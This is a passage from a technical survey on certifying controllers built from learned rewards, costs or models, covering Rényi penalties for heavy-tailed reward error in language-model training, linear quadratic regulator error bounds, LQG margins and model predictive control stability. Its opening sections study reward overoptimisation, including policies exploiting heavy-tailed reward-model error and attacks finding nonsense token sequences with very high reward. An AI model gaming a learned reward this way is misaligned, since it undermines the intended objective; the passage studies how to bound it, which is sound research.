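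Real reward models looked light-tailed in tests by Kwa and colleagues. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used one of the models to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the reward distributions were close to normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, which is a small gain for that much divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

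The theorem proves that bad controllers exist within any KL budget, but training may not find them. A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophe, since a reward that never exceeds 1 cannot average 10. But capping the reward can create a new error. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a trading program would lose its incentive to seek very large gains and avoid very large losses.

### Penalties that withstand heavier tails

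Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0)=\frac1{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y\pi_0(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and at order 2 it equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. Because of the power $\alpha$, multiplying the probability of a rare answer adds a lot to the divergence. For the heavy tail in the table, the order-2 divergence rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 16.1 across the three rows, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

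Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding this divergence bounds the rise in learned reward whenever the tail shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t^k}$, up to scaling, for some $k>0$. This includes many heavy tails but not power laws such as $t^{-3}$. For power laws, the order of the divergence has to suit the tail. Order 2 works for $t^{-3}$, whose variance is finite, but for $t^{-1.5}$ the same construction drives even the order-2 divergence to zero. To get a guarantee on true reward, the designer has to apply the theorem to the overestimate $\Delta$, which requires knowing how heavy the error's tail is.

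In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a learned reward, made heavy-tailed by raising it to a power of 6, 8 or 10. They used the score from a stronger reward model as a substitute for the true reward. Under the KL penalty, this score rose and then collapsed as the language model moved away from the reference. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. They saw the same pattern when the heavy tail came from an attack that searched for nonsensical token sequences with very high rewards.

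All the runs in this comparison used the same penalty coefficient. Because the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, the higher orders also restrained the model more. Part of their advantage may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its shape.

A designer can also build caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains one that is meant to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Training with a KL penalty made the controller perform much better with an ordinary reward model, but worse with the pessimistic one. Dropping the penalty is safe only while the reward model stays pessimistic on the answers the new controller produces, so a certificate would need a bound on the reward model's error on those answers.

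## Certifying a linear controller with a learned cost or model

The general regret bounds are often much larger than the real loss. When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the real loss has an exact formula. A designer can use it to see which errors matter, how fast their effect grows, and how close the bounds in published theorems are to the real loss.

### The regulator and its Riccati equation

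In the general linear quadratic regulator, the state $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers and the input $u$ a list of $d$ numbers. The next state is $Ax+Bu$, and each step costs $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, where the matrices $Q$ and $R$ hold the weights on state and effort. The best controller is $u=Kx$, with a total cost of $x^\top Px$. The matrix $P$ solves the Riccati equation, which is the Bellman equation for this problem, and $K$ follows from $P$:

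$$P=Q+A^\top PA-A^\top PB\,(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA,\qquad K=-(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA$$

In the one-dimensional example, all four matrices equal 1, which gives the earlier undiscounted values of $P=1.618$, $K=-0.618$ and a factor of 0.382 per step. If noise of variance 1 disturbs the state at every step, the total cost is infinite, but the average cost per step is again $P$, so the figures below hold with or without this noise.

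A designer who has only estimates of these matrices can solve the Riccati equation as if the estimates were exact and use the resulting gain. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence.

### A wrong cost

Suppose the model is right but the learned weight on the state is 1.1 instead of 1. The Riccati equation then gives a gain of $-0.634$. To find the true cost of this gain, write $K_*$ for the best gain and $L=1+K$ for the factor by which the gain $K$ multiplies the state at each step. Starting from $x=1$, the loss is exactly

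$$\frac{(1+P)\,(K-K_*)^2}{1-L^2}$$

The gain error appears squared because $K_*$ minimises the cost, and a small move away from a minimum has no first-order effect. Here the gain is off by 0.016 and the loss is 0.0008, or 0.05 per cent of the best cost.

| Learned weight on the state | Gain | True cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.095 | 5.57 | 3.95 |
| 0.1 | −0.270 | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | −0.500 | 1.667 | 0.049 |
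| 1 (correct) | −0.618 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −0.634 | 1.619 | 0.0008 |
| 1.2 | −0.649 | 1.621 | 0.0029 |
| 2 | −0.732 | 1.655 | 0.037 |
| 10 | −0.916 | 1.852 | 0.23 |

Doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the loss by about 3.6, close to the factor of 4 expected if the loss grew with the square of the error. Large errors do more harm when the learned cost puts too little weight on the state than when it puts too much. However large the learned weight is, the gain never goes beyond $-1$, which brings the state to zero in one step at a cost of 2. As the learned weight approaches zero, the controller barely acts and the true cost grows without limit. A designer who is unsure of the weight should therefore err on the high side.

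Since rescaling a cost changes nothing, only the ratio of the two weights matters.

The system remains stable in every row of the table. Let $\hat Q$ and $\hat R$ be the learned weights and $\hat P$ the solution of the Riccati equation for them. Along the path that the controller produces,

$$x_{t+1}^\top\hat Px_{t+1}=x_t^\top\hat Px_t-\big(x_t^\top\hat Qx_t+u_t^\top\hat Ru_t\big)$$

The bracket is positive whenever the state is not zero, so the predicted cost $x^\top\hat Px$ is a Lyapunov function. It falls at every step, and the state goes to zero. The argument requires a correct model, because $x_{t+1}$ has to be the state that really follows, but the learned cost does not have to be close to the true one. To certify stability, the designer only has to check that the learned weight matrices are positive definite, meaning they assign a positive cost to every non-zero state and input.

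A cost is often a weighted sum of terms for several aims, such as accuracy, comfort and energy. If each term is quadratic and never negative, and together the terms penalise every direction, then any positive weights give a stable controller, and choosing the wrong ones only reduces performance.

The guarantee fails in a few cases:

- A learned weight may be zero. If the true system is $1.1x+u$ and the learned cost ignores the state, doing nothing looks free, and the state grows by 10 per cent a step.
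- A regression without constraints may produce a matrix that is not positive. The matrix with rows $(1,\,1.1)$ and $(1.1,\,1)$ has only positive entries, but gives the state $(1,-1)$ a cost of $-0.2$.
- Discounting weakens the argument, because even an exactly optimal discounted controller can destabilise a system, as in the example from De Brusse and colleagues.

### A wrong model

Now suppose the cost is correct but the model is wrong. The designer believes the next state is $x+u$ and uses the gain $-0.618$, but the true next state is $ax+u$. Each step therefore multiplies the state by $a-0.618$.

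| True coefficient $a$ | Factor per step | True cost | Best possible cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.392 | 1.633 | 1.633 | 0.0002 |
| 1.1 | 0.482 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 0.026 |
| 1.2 | 0.582 | 2.09 | 1.95 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.882 | 6.22 | 2.63 | 3.6 |
| 1.6 | 0.982 | 38.7 | 2.90 | 36 |
| 1.618 or more | 1 or more | infinite | finite | infinite |

An error of 0.1 in this coefficient causes about 33 times as much loss as the same error in the state weight. The loss again grows quadratically for small errors, then much faster as the factor per step approaches 1. Errors in the effect of a push are less harmful here. If a push of $u$ really moves the state by $1.2u$, the loss is 0.009, and the system stays stable until pushes are 3.2 times as strong as the designer thinks. It becomes unstable at once if pushes work in the opposite direction.

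With an error bound, the designer can turn this into a certificate. If both coefficients, on $x$ and on $u$, lie within $\epsilon$ of 1, the factor per step is at most $0.382+1.618\,\epsilon$. This stays below 1 as long as $\epsilon<0.382$, so 0.382 is the exact robustness radius for stability. For $\epsilon=0.1$ the factor is at most 0.544, so the true cost is at most $1.382/(1-0.544^2)=1.96$. This calculation uses only the learned model, the gain and the error bound. With many state variables, the worst model in the set is harder to find, so designers use general theorems.

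### Why the loss grows with the square of the error

The best-known such theorem comes from Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. They assume that the designer knows $Q$ and $R$, that both are positive definite, and that there are no more inputs than state variables. They scale the costs so that $R$ is at least 1 in every direction. The estimates of $A$ and $B$ are each within $\epsilon$ of the truth, measured by the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector, and the resulting error in $P$ is at most $f(\epsilon)$, where $f(\epsilon)\ge\epsilon$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the certainty-equivalent controller then loses at most

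$$200\,\sigma^2 d\,\Gamma^9\,\frac{\tau^2}{1-\rho^2}\,f(\epsilon)^2$$

per step on average, provided this number is below $\sigma^2$. Here $\Gamma$ is 1 plus the largest of the norms of $A$, $B$, $P$ and $K_*$. The numbers $\tau$ and $\rho<1$ describe how fast the optimal controller calms the system: after $k$ steps, no initial state has grown by more than a factor of $\tau\rho^k$.

The proof has three steps.

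1. A small error in the model causes a small error in $P$. Subtracting the true Riccati equation from the estimated one leaves an equation for the difference $X$. Its main part is $X-L^\top XL$, where $L$ is the matrix that multiplies the state at each step under the optimal controller. Because $L$ is stable, this part has an inverse. The other terms are of order $\epsilon$ or of second order in $X$, so a fixed-point argument finds a solution of size proportional to $\epsilon$.
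2. A small error in $P$ causes a small error in the gain. The best input minimises a quadratic function that curves upwards at a known minimum rate, so a small change in its slope can shift the minimum only slightly. Mania and colleagues get a gain error of at most $7\Gamma^3f(\epsilon)$, and show that the new gain still stabilises the true system if this is small enough.
3. The matrix version of the loss formula above turns the gain error into a loss, and squares it.

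They finish by proving two bounds, each of which gives an explicit $f$. The first applies to controllable systems, where some sequence of inputs can take the system from any state to any other in at most $n$ steps. This bound is larger when such moves require very strong inputs. The second requires only that some gain stabilises the system, and it also allows errors in $Q$. Both bounds are proportional to $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small, so the loss is proportional to $\epsilon^2$.

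No single constant works for all systems. If the true effect of a control input is as small as the error in its estimate, the estimated effect may be zero. A state that does not settle by itself then has infinite estimated cost, and the Riccati equation has no solution.

The one-dimensional example shows how loose the theorem's bound is. Here $\Gamma=2.618$, $\tau=1$ and $\rho=0.382$, and the worst-case error in $P$ is about $2.34\,\epsilon$. Even with this exact value for $f$, the theorem bounds the loss by about $7.4\text{ million}\times\epsilon^2$, while the true worst case for small errors is about $3.7\,\epsilon^2$. The proviso restricts the theorem to $\epsilon$ below about 0.0004, although the gain tolerates errors up to 0.382. Mania and colleagues say they chose short expressions over sharp ones, and the constants also depend on the true system, which the designer does not have. The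 theorem is good evidence about the rate at which more data helps, but it does not provide usable numbers for a certificate.

*Towards a Dimension-Free Understanding of Adaptive Linear Control* (Perdomo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) weights the error in $A$ by how much the state varies in each direction while a stabilising controller collects data, so errors in directions the state hardly visits count for little. The bound on the loss is still essentially quadratic, and it stays finite for some systems with infinitely many state variables, where earlier bounds give no guarantee. It also requires the unweighted error to be below some small constant, because otherwise the new controller could drive the state into a direction where the model is badly wrong.

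### Controllers that allow for the error

Before this theorem, Dean and colleagues had designed a controller that takes the model error into account when choosing the gain. As Mania and colleagues report the result, its loss is at most

$$10\,(1+\|K_*\|)\,\Psi\,J_*\,\epsilon$$

plus terms of order $\epsilon^2$, where $J_*$ is the best average cost and $\Psi$ measures how strongly the optimal closed loop can amplify a disturbance. The bound holds for $\epsilon$ up to $1/(5(1+\|K_*\|)\Psi)$. In the example $\Psi$ is 1.618, so the bound is about $42\,\epsilon$ and covers errors up to 0.076, a range some 200 times wider than the one for certainty equivalence.

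Whether a loss bound proportional to $\epsilon^2$ is smaller than one proportional to $\epsilon$ depends on the constants. With the constants above, the quadratic bound is smaller only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.000006. Bounds can mislead about how the controllers perform, but Dean and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments. Certainty equivalence did better once the estimates were good, and the robust design was safer when they were poor.

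The rate matters most for someone who can keep collecting data. The error in estimated coefficients shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples, so a quadratic loss shrinks like $1/N$. With a hundred times more data, the quadratic loss becomes a hundred times smaller, while the linear bound becomes only ten times smaller.

Whether the bound on the loss is linear or quadratic in the model error also affects how much a controller should experiment while it works. The controller has to add random pushes to identify the model. Over $T$ steps, pushes with variance $v$ add about $Tv$ to the total loss, and the squared model error is about $1/(Tv)$. If the loss per step from model error is proportional to this square, the total is about $Tv+1/v$, which is smallest at $v=1/\sqrt T$ and then grows like $\sqrt T$. With the linear bound, the best choice of $v$ gives a total that grows like $T^{2/3}$.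 Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the totals are 1,000 with the quadratic bound and 10,000 with the linear one.

### Bounds from the learned model alone

Newton, Balzano and Seiler (2026), in *A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations*, compare two regulator problems whose matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ differ by at most $\epsilon$, where $Q=C^\top C$. Their bound on the difference in $P$ replaces $\tau$ and $\rho$ with one number:

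$$c=\max_{|z|\ge1}\big\|(zI-L_1)^{-1}\big\|$$

where $L_1$ is the closed-loop matrix of the first problem. This is the largest factor by which the closed loop can amplify a steady or oscillating disturbance, and standard software computes it. In the example, a constant disturbance of 1 shifts the state by $1/(1-0.382)=1.618$, which is the value of $c$.

All the constants belong to the first problem. A designer can therefore take the learned model as the first problem and the unknown truth as the second, which makes two intermediate results in the paper directly useful. One says that the gain $K_1$ from the first problem also stabilises the second if

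$$\epsilon<\frac{0.5}{c\,(1+\|K_1\|)}$$

In the example this gives 0.191, half the true radius of 0.382. The factor of 0.5 limits how much $c$ can grow, but stability alone would allow a factor of 1.

The other result bounds the rise in cost when $K_1$ runs on the second system. For $\epsilon=0.01$ in the example, it limits the true cost to at most 0.58 above the predicted 1.618. The actual increase is at most 0.05, even if the state weight is wrong too. The bound is more than ten times too high, but it is valid, and the designer can compute it without knowing the true system.

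The main theorem is looser. It bounds the change in $P$ in both directions, but in the example it allows a change of about $10{,}600\,\epsilon$ when the true change is $4.7\,\epsilon$. It also holds only below a threshold that Newton and colleagues prove exists but do not write out. They consider their bound not directly comparable with that of Mania and colleagues, because the two use different measures of stability.

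The weaker assumptions are a clearer gain. The earlier bound that allows errors in $Q$ requires the cost to be observable, meaning that every part of the state eventually affects it. Newton and colleagues require only detectability, so the cost can omit parts of the state that settle by themselves. For example, a learned cost for a heating system could leave out the temperature of a wall that cools on its own.

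### Errors at every step of learning

So far the designer has solved the Riccati equation exactly for slightly wrong matrices. Many learning algorithms instead approach the solution in rounds, with a new error in each. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current gain and improving it. In the robot example, it starts with the weak controller $u=-0.1x$, which has a cost of 5.32. The next three controllers have costs of 1.75, 1.619 and 1.618.

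Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, treat the algorithm itself as a dynamical system, with the current $P_i$ as its state and the evaluation errors as a disturbance. The property they prove has the form

$$\|P_i-P_*\|\le\beta\big(\|P_0-P_*\|,\,i\big)+g(\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in any round. The first term fades as the rounds go on, and the second shrinks to zero with $\delta$. Control theorists call this input-to-state stability. It rules out errors that accumulate from round to round. "Small-disturbance" input-to-state stability means that the inequality holds only for $\delta$ below some limit, though from any stabilising starting gain. If the errors die out, the algorithm converges to the exact optimum.

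An older bound for discounted problems multiplies the error by the square of the effective horizon, so it becomes infinite without discounting. Pang and Jiang cover the undiscounted case and prove that a limit on $\delta$ exists, but they give no formula for it.

For the one-dimensional system, the improvement step sets the new gain to minus the ratio of two evaluated numbers, $P$ and $1+P$, and any ratio between 0 and 2 stabilises the system. No stabilising gain has a cost below 1.618, so errors of less than 1.2 in each number cannot produce an unstable controller. This guarantees only stability, and the cost can be very large when the errors are close to 1.2. With errors of at most 0.1, the loss settles below about 0.013.

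Pang and Jiang tested their learning algorithm on a system with three state variables, running it 100 times for each amount of data. As the data grew from 200 to a million steps, the share of runs in which every gain was stabilising rose to 100%. In *Robust Policy Iteration for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2020), Pang, Bian and Jiang had proved a similar result for continuous time and tested it on a model of a chemical reactor. The final error there grew in proportion to the disturbance, whether the starting gain was near the optimum or far from it. The errors both papers cover include inaccurate cost weights, such as weights inferred from an expert's behaviour.

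Gradient methods adjust the gain directly, by moving it in the direction that lowers the cost. A small example in Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2024), in *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows*, shows why only small errors are tolerable. The system is $\dot x=x+u$ in continuous time, with all weights equal to 1 and the controller $u=-zx$. It is stable for $z>1$, and the slope of the cost with respect to $z$ is

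$$\frac12-\frac1{(z-1)^2}$$

The slope is zero at the best gain, $z=2.41$, and stays below $\frac12$ for all $z$. If the estimated slope is always too low by $\frac12$, it is negative everywhere, and the algorithm raises the gain forever. An error of 0.1 in the same direction moves the final gain only to 2.58, with a loss of 0.009. An error of 0.4 moves it to 4.16, with a loss of 0.48, and an error of 0.49 moves it to 11, with a loss of 3.7. The example also corrects a claim in an earlier paper by Sontag that the slope grows without limit as the cost does. That claim would have implied tolerance of errors of any size.

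Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable*, extend the analysis to the separate steps that a computer takes, and do put a number on "small". They show that when the cost exceeds the optimum by $r$, the gradient is at least

$$\alpha(r)=\frac{r}{b_1r+b_2}$$

which levels off at $1/b_1$. The algorithm tolerates gradient errors below $1/(2b_1)$. If the errors never exceed $e$, the excess cost eventually falls to at most the value of $r$ at which $\alpha(r)=2e$. For the system $\dot x=x+u$ this guarantees tolerance of errors below 0.25, half the exact limit. For an error of 0.1 it guarantees an excess cost of at most 0.24, when the actual excess is below 0.01.

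The formulas for $b_1$ and $b_2$ contain the true system matrices and the optimal gain. A designer who is learning because these are unknown cannot evaluate the formulas, and would need the worst-case values over a range of possible systems. The result also limits the length of each step, because a long step can leave the set of stabilising gains, and this limit also depends on the true system. The same paper proves small-disturbance stability for natural gradient and Gauss–Newton methods, which rescale the gradient before each step.

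### When the controller cannot see the whole state

All these results assume exact readings of the full state. If the controller has only noisy readings of part of it, the best controller first estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each new reading. It then applies the regulator's gain to the estimate. Finding this controller is called the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem. John Doyle showed in 1978 that optimal LQG controllers have no guaranteed gain margin, meaning that there is no range of errors in the input's strength that all of them tolerate.

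A system with two state variables shows how small the margin can be:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+m\,u$$

The model says $m=1$. The cost is $60(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$, and the best controller for exact readings is $u=-10(x_1+x_2)$. It stabilises the system for every $m$ above 0.2, without any upper limit. Now let the controller measure only $x_1$, with noise of intensity 1, while noise of intensity 60 pushes both variables together. The optimal filter multiplies each surprise in the reading by 10. The constant term in the characteristic polynomial of the whole loop is then

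$$1+100\,(1-m)$$

This must be positive for the loop to be stable, so the system becomes unstable when pushes are more than 1 per cent stronger than the model predicts.

An error in the learned cost can further reduce the controller's tolerance for errors in the model. If the learned weight is 320 instead of 60, the regulator's gain doubles to 20 and the 100 in the formula becomes 200. The controller still stabilises the system if the model is exactly right, but it tolerates an error of only 0.5 per cent. With partial readings, positive learned weights therefore guarantee stability only if the model is correct.

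Noisy readings do not always have this effect. If the one-dimensional system's readings have noise of variance 1, the same as the noise on its state, the system still tolerates pushes up to 3.2 times as strong as modeled.

Mania and colleagues prove that for LQG, too, the loss grows with the square of the error once the error is small enough. This is consistent with Doyle's result, because how small the error must be depends on the system, and the limit can be arbitrarily small. Their constant for LQG contains the 26th power of a number like $\Gamma$, so it is even less suited to numerical use than the constant for exact readings. A designer with partial readings has to compute the margin of the finished loop, including the filter, and recompute it whenever the learned cost changes.

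## Certifying stability and safety of a nonlinear controller

For a linear system with a quadratic cost, solving the Riccati equation yields a Lyapunov function. For a nonlinear system, the designer has to construct one another way, for example from the physical energy, a planner's predicted cost, or a trained neural network. The designer then has to check that errors in the learned model cannot stop it from decreasing.

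### How much model error the decrease can absorb

Let $\hat f(x)$ be the next state that the learned model predicts when the controller acts in state $x$, and $f(x)$ the true next state. Suppose a function $V$ falls by at least $m(x)$ per step in the model:

$$V(\hat f(x))\le V(x)-m(x)$$

Suppose also that the prediction is wrong by at most $e(x)$, and that $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. At the true next state, $V$ can then be at most $L\,e(x)$ higher than at the predicted one, so

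$$V(f(x))\le V(x)-m(x)+L\,e(x)$$

$V$ still falls in the real system wherever $L\,e(x)<m(x)$. The designer can compute $m$ and $L$ from the learned model, the controller and $V$, but needs data or assumptions about the real system to bound $e$.

In the one-dimensional linear system, the closed loop multiplies the state by 0.382 at each step. With $V=|x|$, the constant $L$ is 1 and $V$ decreases by $0.618|x|$ per step. If both model coefficients may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the prediction is wrong by at most $1.618\,\epsilon|x|$. The condition becomes $\epsilon<0.382$, which is the exact radius found earlier.

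Another choice of $V$ can give a much worse answer. The optimal cost $1.618x^2$ falls by $1.382x^2$ per step, but its largest slope on the region $|x|\le10$ is $L=32.4$. With an error of $0.1|x|$, the test confirms a decrease only for $|x|$ above 2.3, even though the state converges to zero. Using the slope near $x$ instead of the largest slope, or taking the square root of $V$, removes this problem.

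Whether a nonlinear system tolerates a model error usually depends on where the run starts. Suppose the true next state is $0.382x+0.05x^3$ and the model leaves out the cubic term. The error, $0.05|x|^3$, is smaller than $0.618|x|$ only for $|x|<3.5$. A run that starts at 3 goes to zero, but one that starts at 4 moves to 4.7 and keeps growing. A certificate therefore covers a region of the form $V(x)\le c$ in which the designer has checked the inequality everywhere except at the target. A run that starts in this region cannot leave it, because $V$ would have to rise for it to do so.

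The true reward does not appear in the inequality. An error in the learned reward may produce a different controller, but the designer checks whichever controller results, so the certificate can be valid for a system that reliably settles at the wrong target.

### Error at the target

Suppose the error is at most proportional to the size of the state, $e(x)\le c|x|$. Each step in the linear example then multiplies $|x|$ by at most $0.382+c$, so the state converges to the target if $c<0.618$.

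A constant error allows less. If the prediction is wrong by at most $w$ wherever the system is, then $|x_{t+1}|\le0.382|x_t|+w$, and repeating this gives

$$|x_t|\le0.382^{\,t}\,|x_0|+\frac{w}{1-0.382}$$

The first term fades and the second equals $1.618w$. With $w=0.1$, the state ends up within about 0.16 of the target. Control engineers call such a system ultimately bounded. No smaller neighbourhood is possible in general, because a constant disturbance of size $w$ brings the state to exactly $1.618w$.

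For the system to converge to the target itself, the model must be exact there. Bold, Schimperna and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential stability of data-driven nonlinear MPC based on input/output models*, achieve this with kernel interpolation, which fits a smooth function through every data point. Because the model has no error at the data points, they include the target as one of those points, together with the input that holds the system there. The error bound then grows with distance from the target, and it shrinks everywhere as the data fill the region. They assume that the data are noise-free and that the true dynamics belong to a chosen class of smooth functions.

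### Why a planner's cost works as a Lyapunov function

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses inputs by planning. At each step, the controller measures the state, searches for the sequence of $N$ inputs with the lowest predicted cost, applies the first input, and plans again from the new state. Write $\ell(x,u)$ for the cost of one step and $V_f$ for the terminal cost, an estimate of all costs after the plan ends. The lowest predicted cost is

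$$J(x)=\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V_f(x_N)\Big]$$

After one step, the controller could keep the remaining $N-1$ inputs and add one more input $u$ at the end. The best new plan costs no more than this one, so in the model

$$J(x_1)\le J(x)-\ell(x,u_0)+\big[\ell(x_N,u)+V_f(x_{N+1})-V_f(x_N)\big]$$

If some $u$ makes the bracket zero or negative, $J$ falls by at least the cost of the step just taken.

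For the linear system with $V_f=px^2$, such a $u$ exists exactly when $p\ge1.618$, the coefficient of the true cost-to-go. A learned cost-to-go of this form therefore passes the test if $p$ is too high and fails if it is too low, although any positive $p$ stabilises this system. If the learned cost-to-go may be wrong by $\eta$ in either direction at any state, the bracket can be as large as $2\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$, $J$ is then guaranteed to fall only while $|x|$ is above 0.14, so the proof shows convergence only to a neighbourhood of the origin.

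A designer can also drop the terminal cost and plan further ahead. The bracket is then only the cost of one extra step at the end of the plan, which is small if the plan nearly reaches the target. In the linear system, a planner that looks one step ahead does nothing, because the benefit of a push comes after its plan ends. Looking two steps ahead gives $u=-0.5x$, and looking three steps ahead gives $u=-0.6x$, which is close to the optimal $u=-0.618x$.

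Model error enters through the inequality at the start of this section. Since the controller measures the state before every plan, only the error of a single step counts, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant $L$ of $J$. Caldarelli, Kachaiev and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Control Switching Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Operator Regression*, give a formula for this constant. If the cost of step $t$ changes by at most $L_t$ per unit of distance, and the dynamics can stretch distances by a factor of $R$ per step, then

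$$L\le\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}L_t\,R^{\,t}$$

With $L_t=1$ and $R=1.2$, this is 187 for a 20-step plan and about 7,300 for a 40-step plan. Planning further ahead makes the decrease in the model more certain, but it can make $J$ far more sensitive to model error.

### Results for learned models and learned planners

Bold and colleagues study a planner that has no terminal cost and whose only information about the system is recorded inputs and outputs. It uses a list of the last few inputs and outputs as its state. An output may pass through its target while the rest of the system is still moving, so $J$ can be low and then rise. They therefore use $J+W$ as the Lyapunov function, where $W$ is a weighted sum of recent squared outputs and inputs.

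They prove exponential convergence if the model error is proportional to the state and input, with small enough constants, and the horizon is long enough. If $J$ never exceeds $\gamma W$ and the state covers $\nu$ past steps, the horizon has to exceed

$$1+\frac{\ln(\gamma\nu)}{\ln(1+\gamma)-\ln(\gamma+1-1/\nu)}$$

For $\gamma=10$ and $\nu=2$, this means 66 steps. The theorem states that a small enough error bound exists but doesn't give its value. One factor multiplying the error in the proof is the model's Lipschitz constant raised to the power of the horizon, which is about 168,000 for a constant of 1.2 and 66 steps. As in the linear case, the theorem is more useful for understanding than for calculation.

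Bold and colleagues simulated two connected water tanks with a horizon of 20 steps. $J$ alone did not decrease steadily with any of the learned models. $J+W$ decreased steadily with the models learned from 500 and 2,500 data points, but not with the model learned from 100.

Caldarelli and colleagues allow only a finite list of inputs. Such a system may never settle, just as a heater that is either fully on or off keeps the temperature moving around its target. They therefore bound the total discounted cost instead of proving convergence:

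$$\text{cost}\le\frac1\alpha\Big(V_\infty+B\,\xi+B\,\rho(\varepsilon)\Big)$$

Here $V_\infty$ is the best possible cost, and $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the effect of a one-step model error $\varepsilon$ on the value function. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\xi$ describe how reliably that function decreases along the model's predictions, and Caldarelli and colleagues assume this decrease without proving it. With discounting, the factor $B$ is the effective horizon, which is 10,000 in their simulations, so the bound is informative only when the error is tiny. Under their learning theorem, the error shrinks at best as the inverse sixth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes at least 64 times as much data.

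In both of these papers, the model is finished before the controller starts. In *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints and Unbounded Stochastic Noise*, Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a linear model while controlling the system, with limited inputs and unbounded noise. Some systems cannot be stabilized under these conditions. If the next state is $1.1x+u$ plus noise and $u$ cannot exceed 1 in size, no controller can bring the state back once it exceeds 10 in size, and unbounded noise will eventually push it there. They therefore assume that the system does not amplify its state by itself.

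Small model errors can also matter more far from the target. In one of their examples with two state variables, an error of 0.01 in one coefficient changes the planner's push by 5 when the second variable is 1,000. Far from the target, their controller switches to a simpler rule with bounded pushes, which limits the effect of model errors. They derive stability bounds that hold with high probability, and aim for convergence to a neighbourhood whose size is proportional to that of the noise.

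Solving an optimisation problem at every step may take too long, so some designers train a neural network to imitate the planner. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, assume an exact model and require every planned input from the network to be within $\bar e$ of the planner's. An input error moves the next state by at most $v_2\bar e$, where $v_2$ is the system's sensitivity to its input, so the network's error acts like a constant disturbance. Over $i$ steps the predicted path can drift by

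$$v_2\,\bar e\,\big(1+v_1+\dots+v_1^{\,i-1}\big)$$

where $v_1$ is the sensitivity to the state. They tighten the planner's limits on states and inputs by these amounts, so that the network still respects the original limits.

With a constant $\bar e$, the proof guarantees only ultimate boundedness. To reach the target itself, the controller switches to a linear rule once the state enters a small region around it, so the network only has to bring the state into that region.

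The example has two state variables and inputs between $-2$ and 2, and it required $\bar e=0.00026$. The network has eight hidden layers and was trained on six million solved planning problems. The tightened limits made only 95 of about 160,000 starting states on a grid infeasible.

The paper tests statistically whether the network meets the error limit, by running it from random starting states and comparing its control inputs with the planner's. If all of 1,000 runs met the limit, the paper's inequality would guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the network meets it from at least 99.1 per cent of starting states. Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only 96 per cent.

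The terminal cost can be learned as well. In *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates*, Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on earlier runs of the same task to provide both the terminal cost and the region where each plan must end. Under their assumptions, which include a known model, the state converges and the cost does not rise from one run to the next.

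| Work | Learned part | Condition on the error | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and colleagues | Nonlinear model | Proportional to state and input, and small | Exponential convergence to the target |
| Caldarelli and colleagues | Nonlinear model, finite list of inputs | Bounded, with the decrease assumed | Bound on total discounted cost |
| Lei and colleagues | Linear model, during operation | Shrinks as data arrive | Stability bounds with high probability |
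| Yu, Sun and colleagues | The planner | Constant limit on each input | A neighbourhood, or the target after switching |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Terminal cost and region | Certificate conditions hold, model exact | Convergence to the target |

When a designer learns both the model and the planner, the true next state differs from the planned one by the sum of the two errors. The decrease has to exceed the effect of that sum, so citing two of these theorems together is not enough.

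### Training a controller together with its certificate

When no planner or physical energy supplies a Lyapunov function, a neural network can represent one. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) describe the usual method in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, which is to train this network together with a second one that represents the controller. A Lyapunov function must be zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every path. The training loss adds a penalty at each sampled state where one of these conditions fails, so training adjusts both the controller and the function to meet the conditions.

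For safety, a barrier function $B$ takes the place of $V$. It is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one, and wherever $B\ge0$ its rate of change satisfies

$$\dot B\ge-B$$

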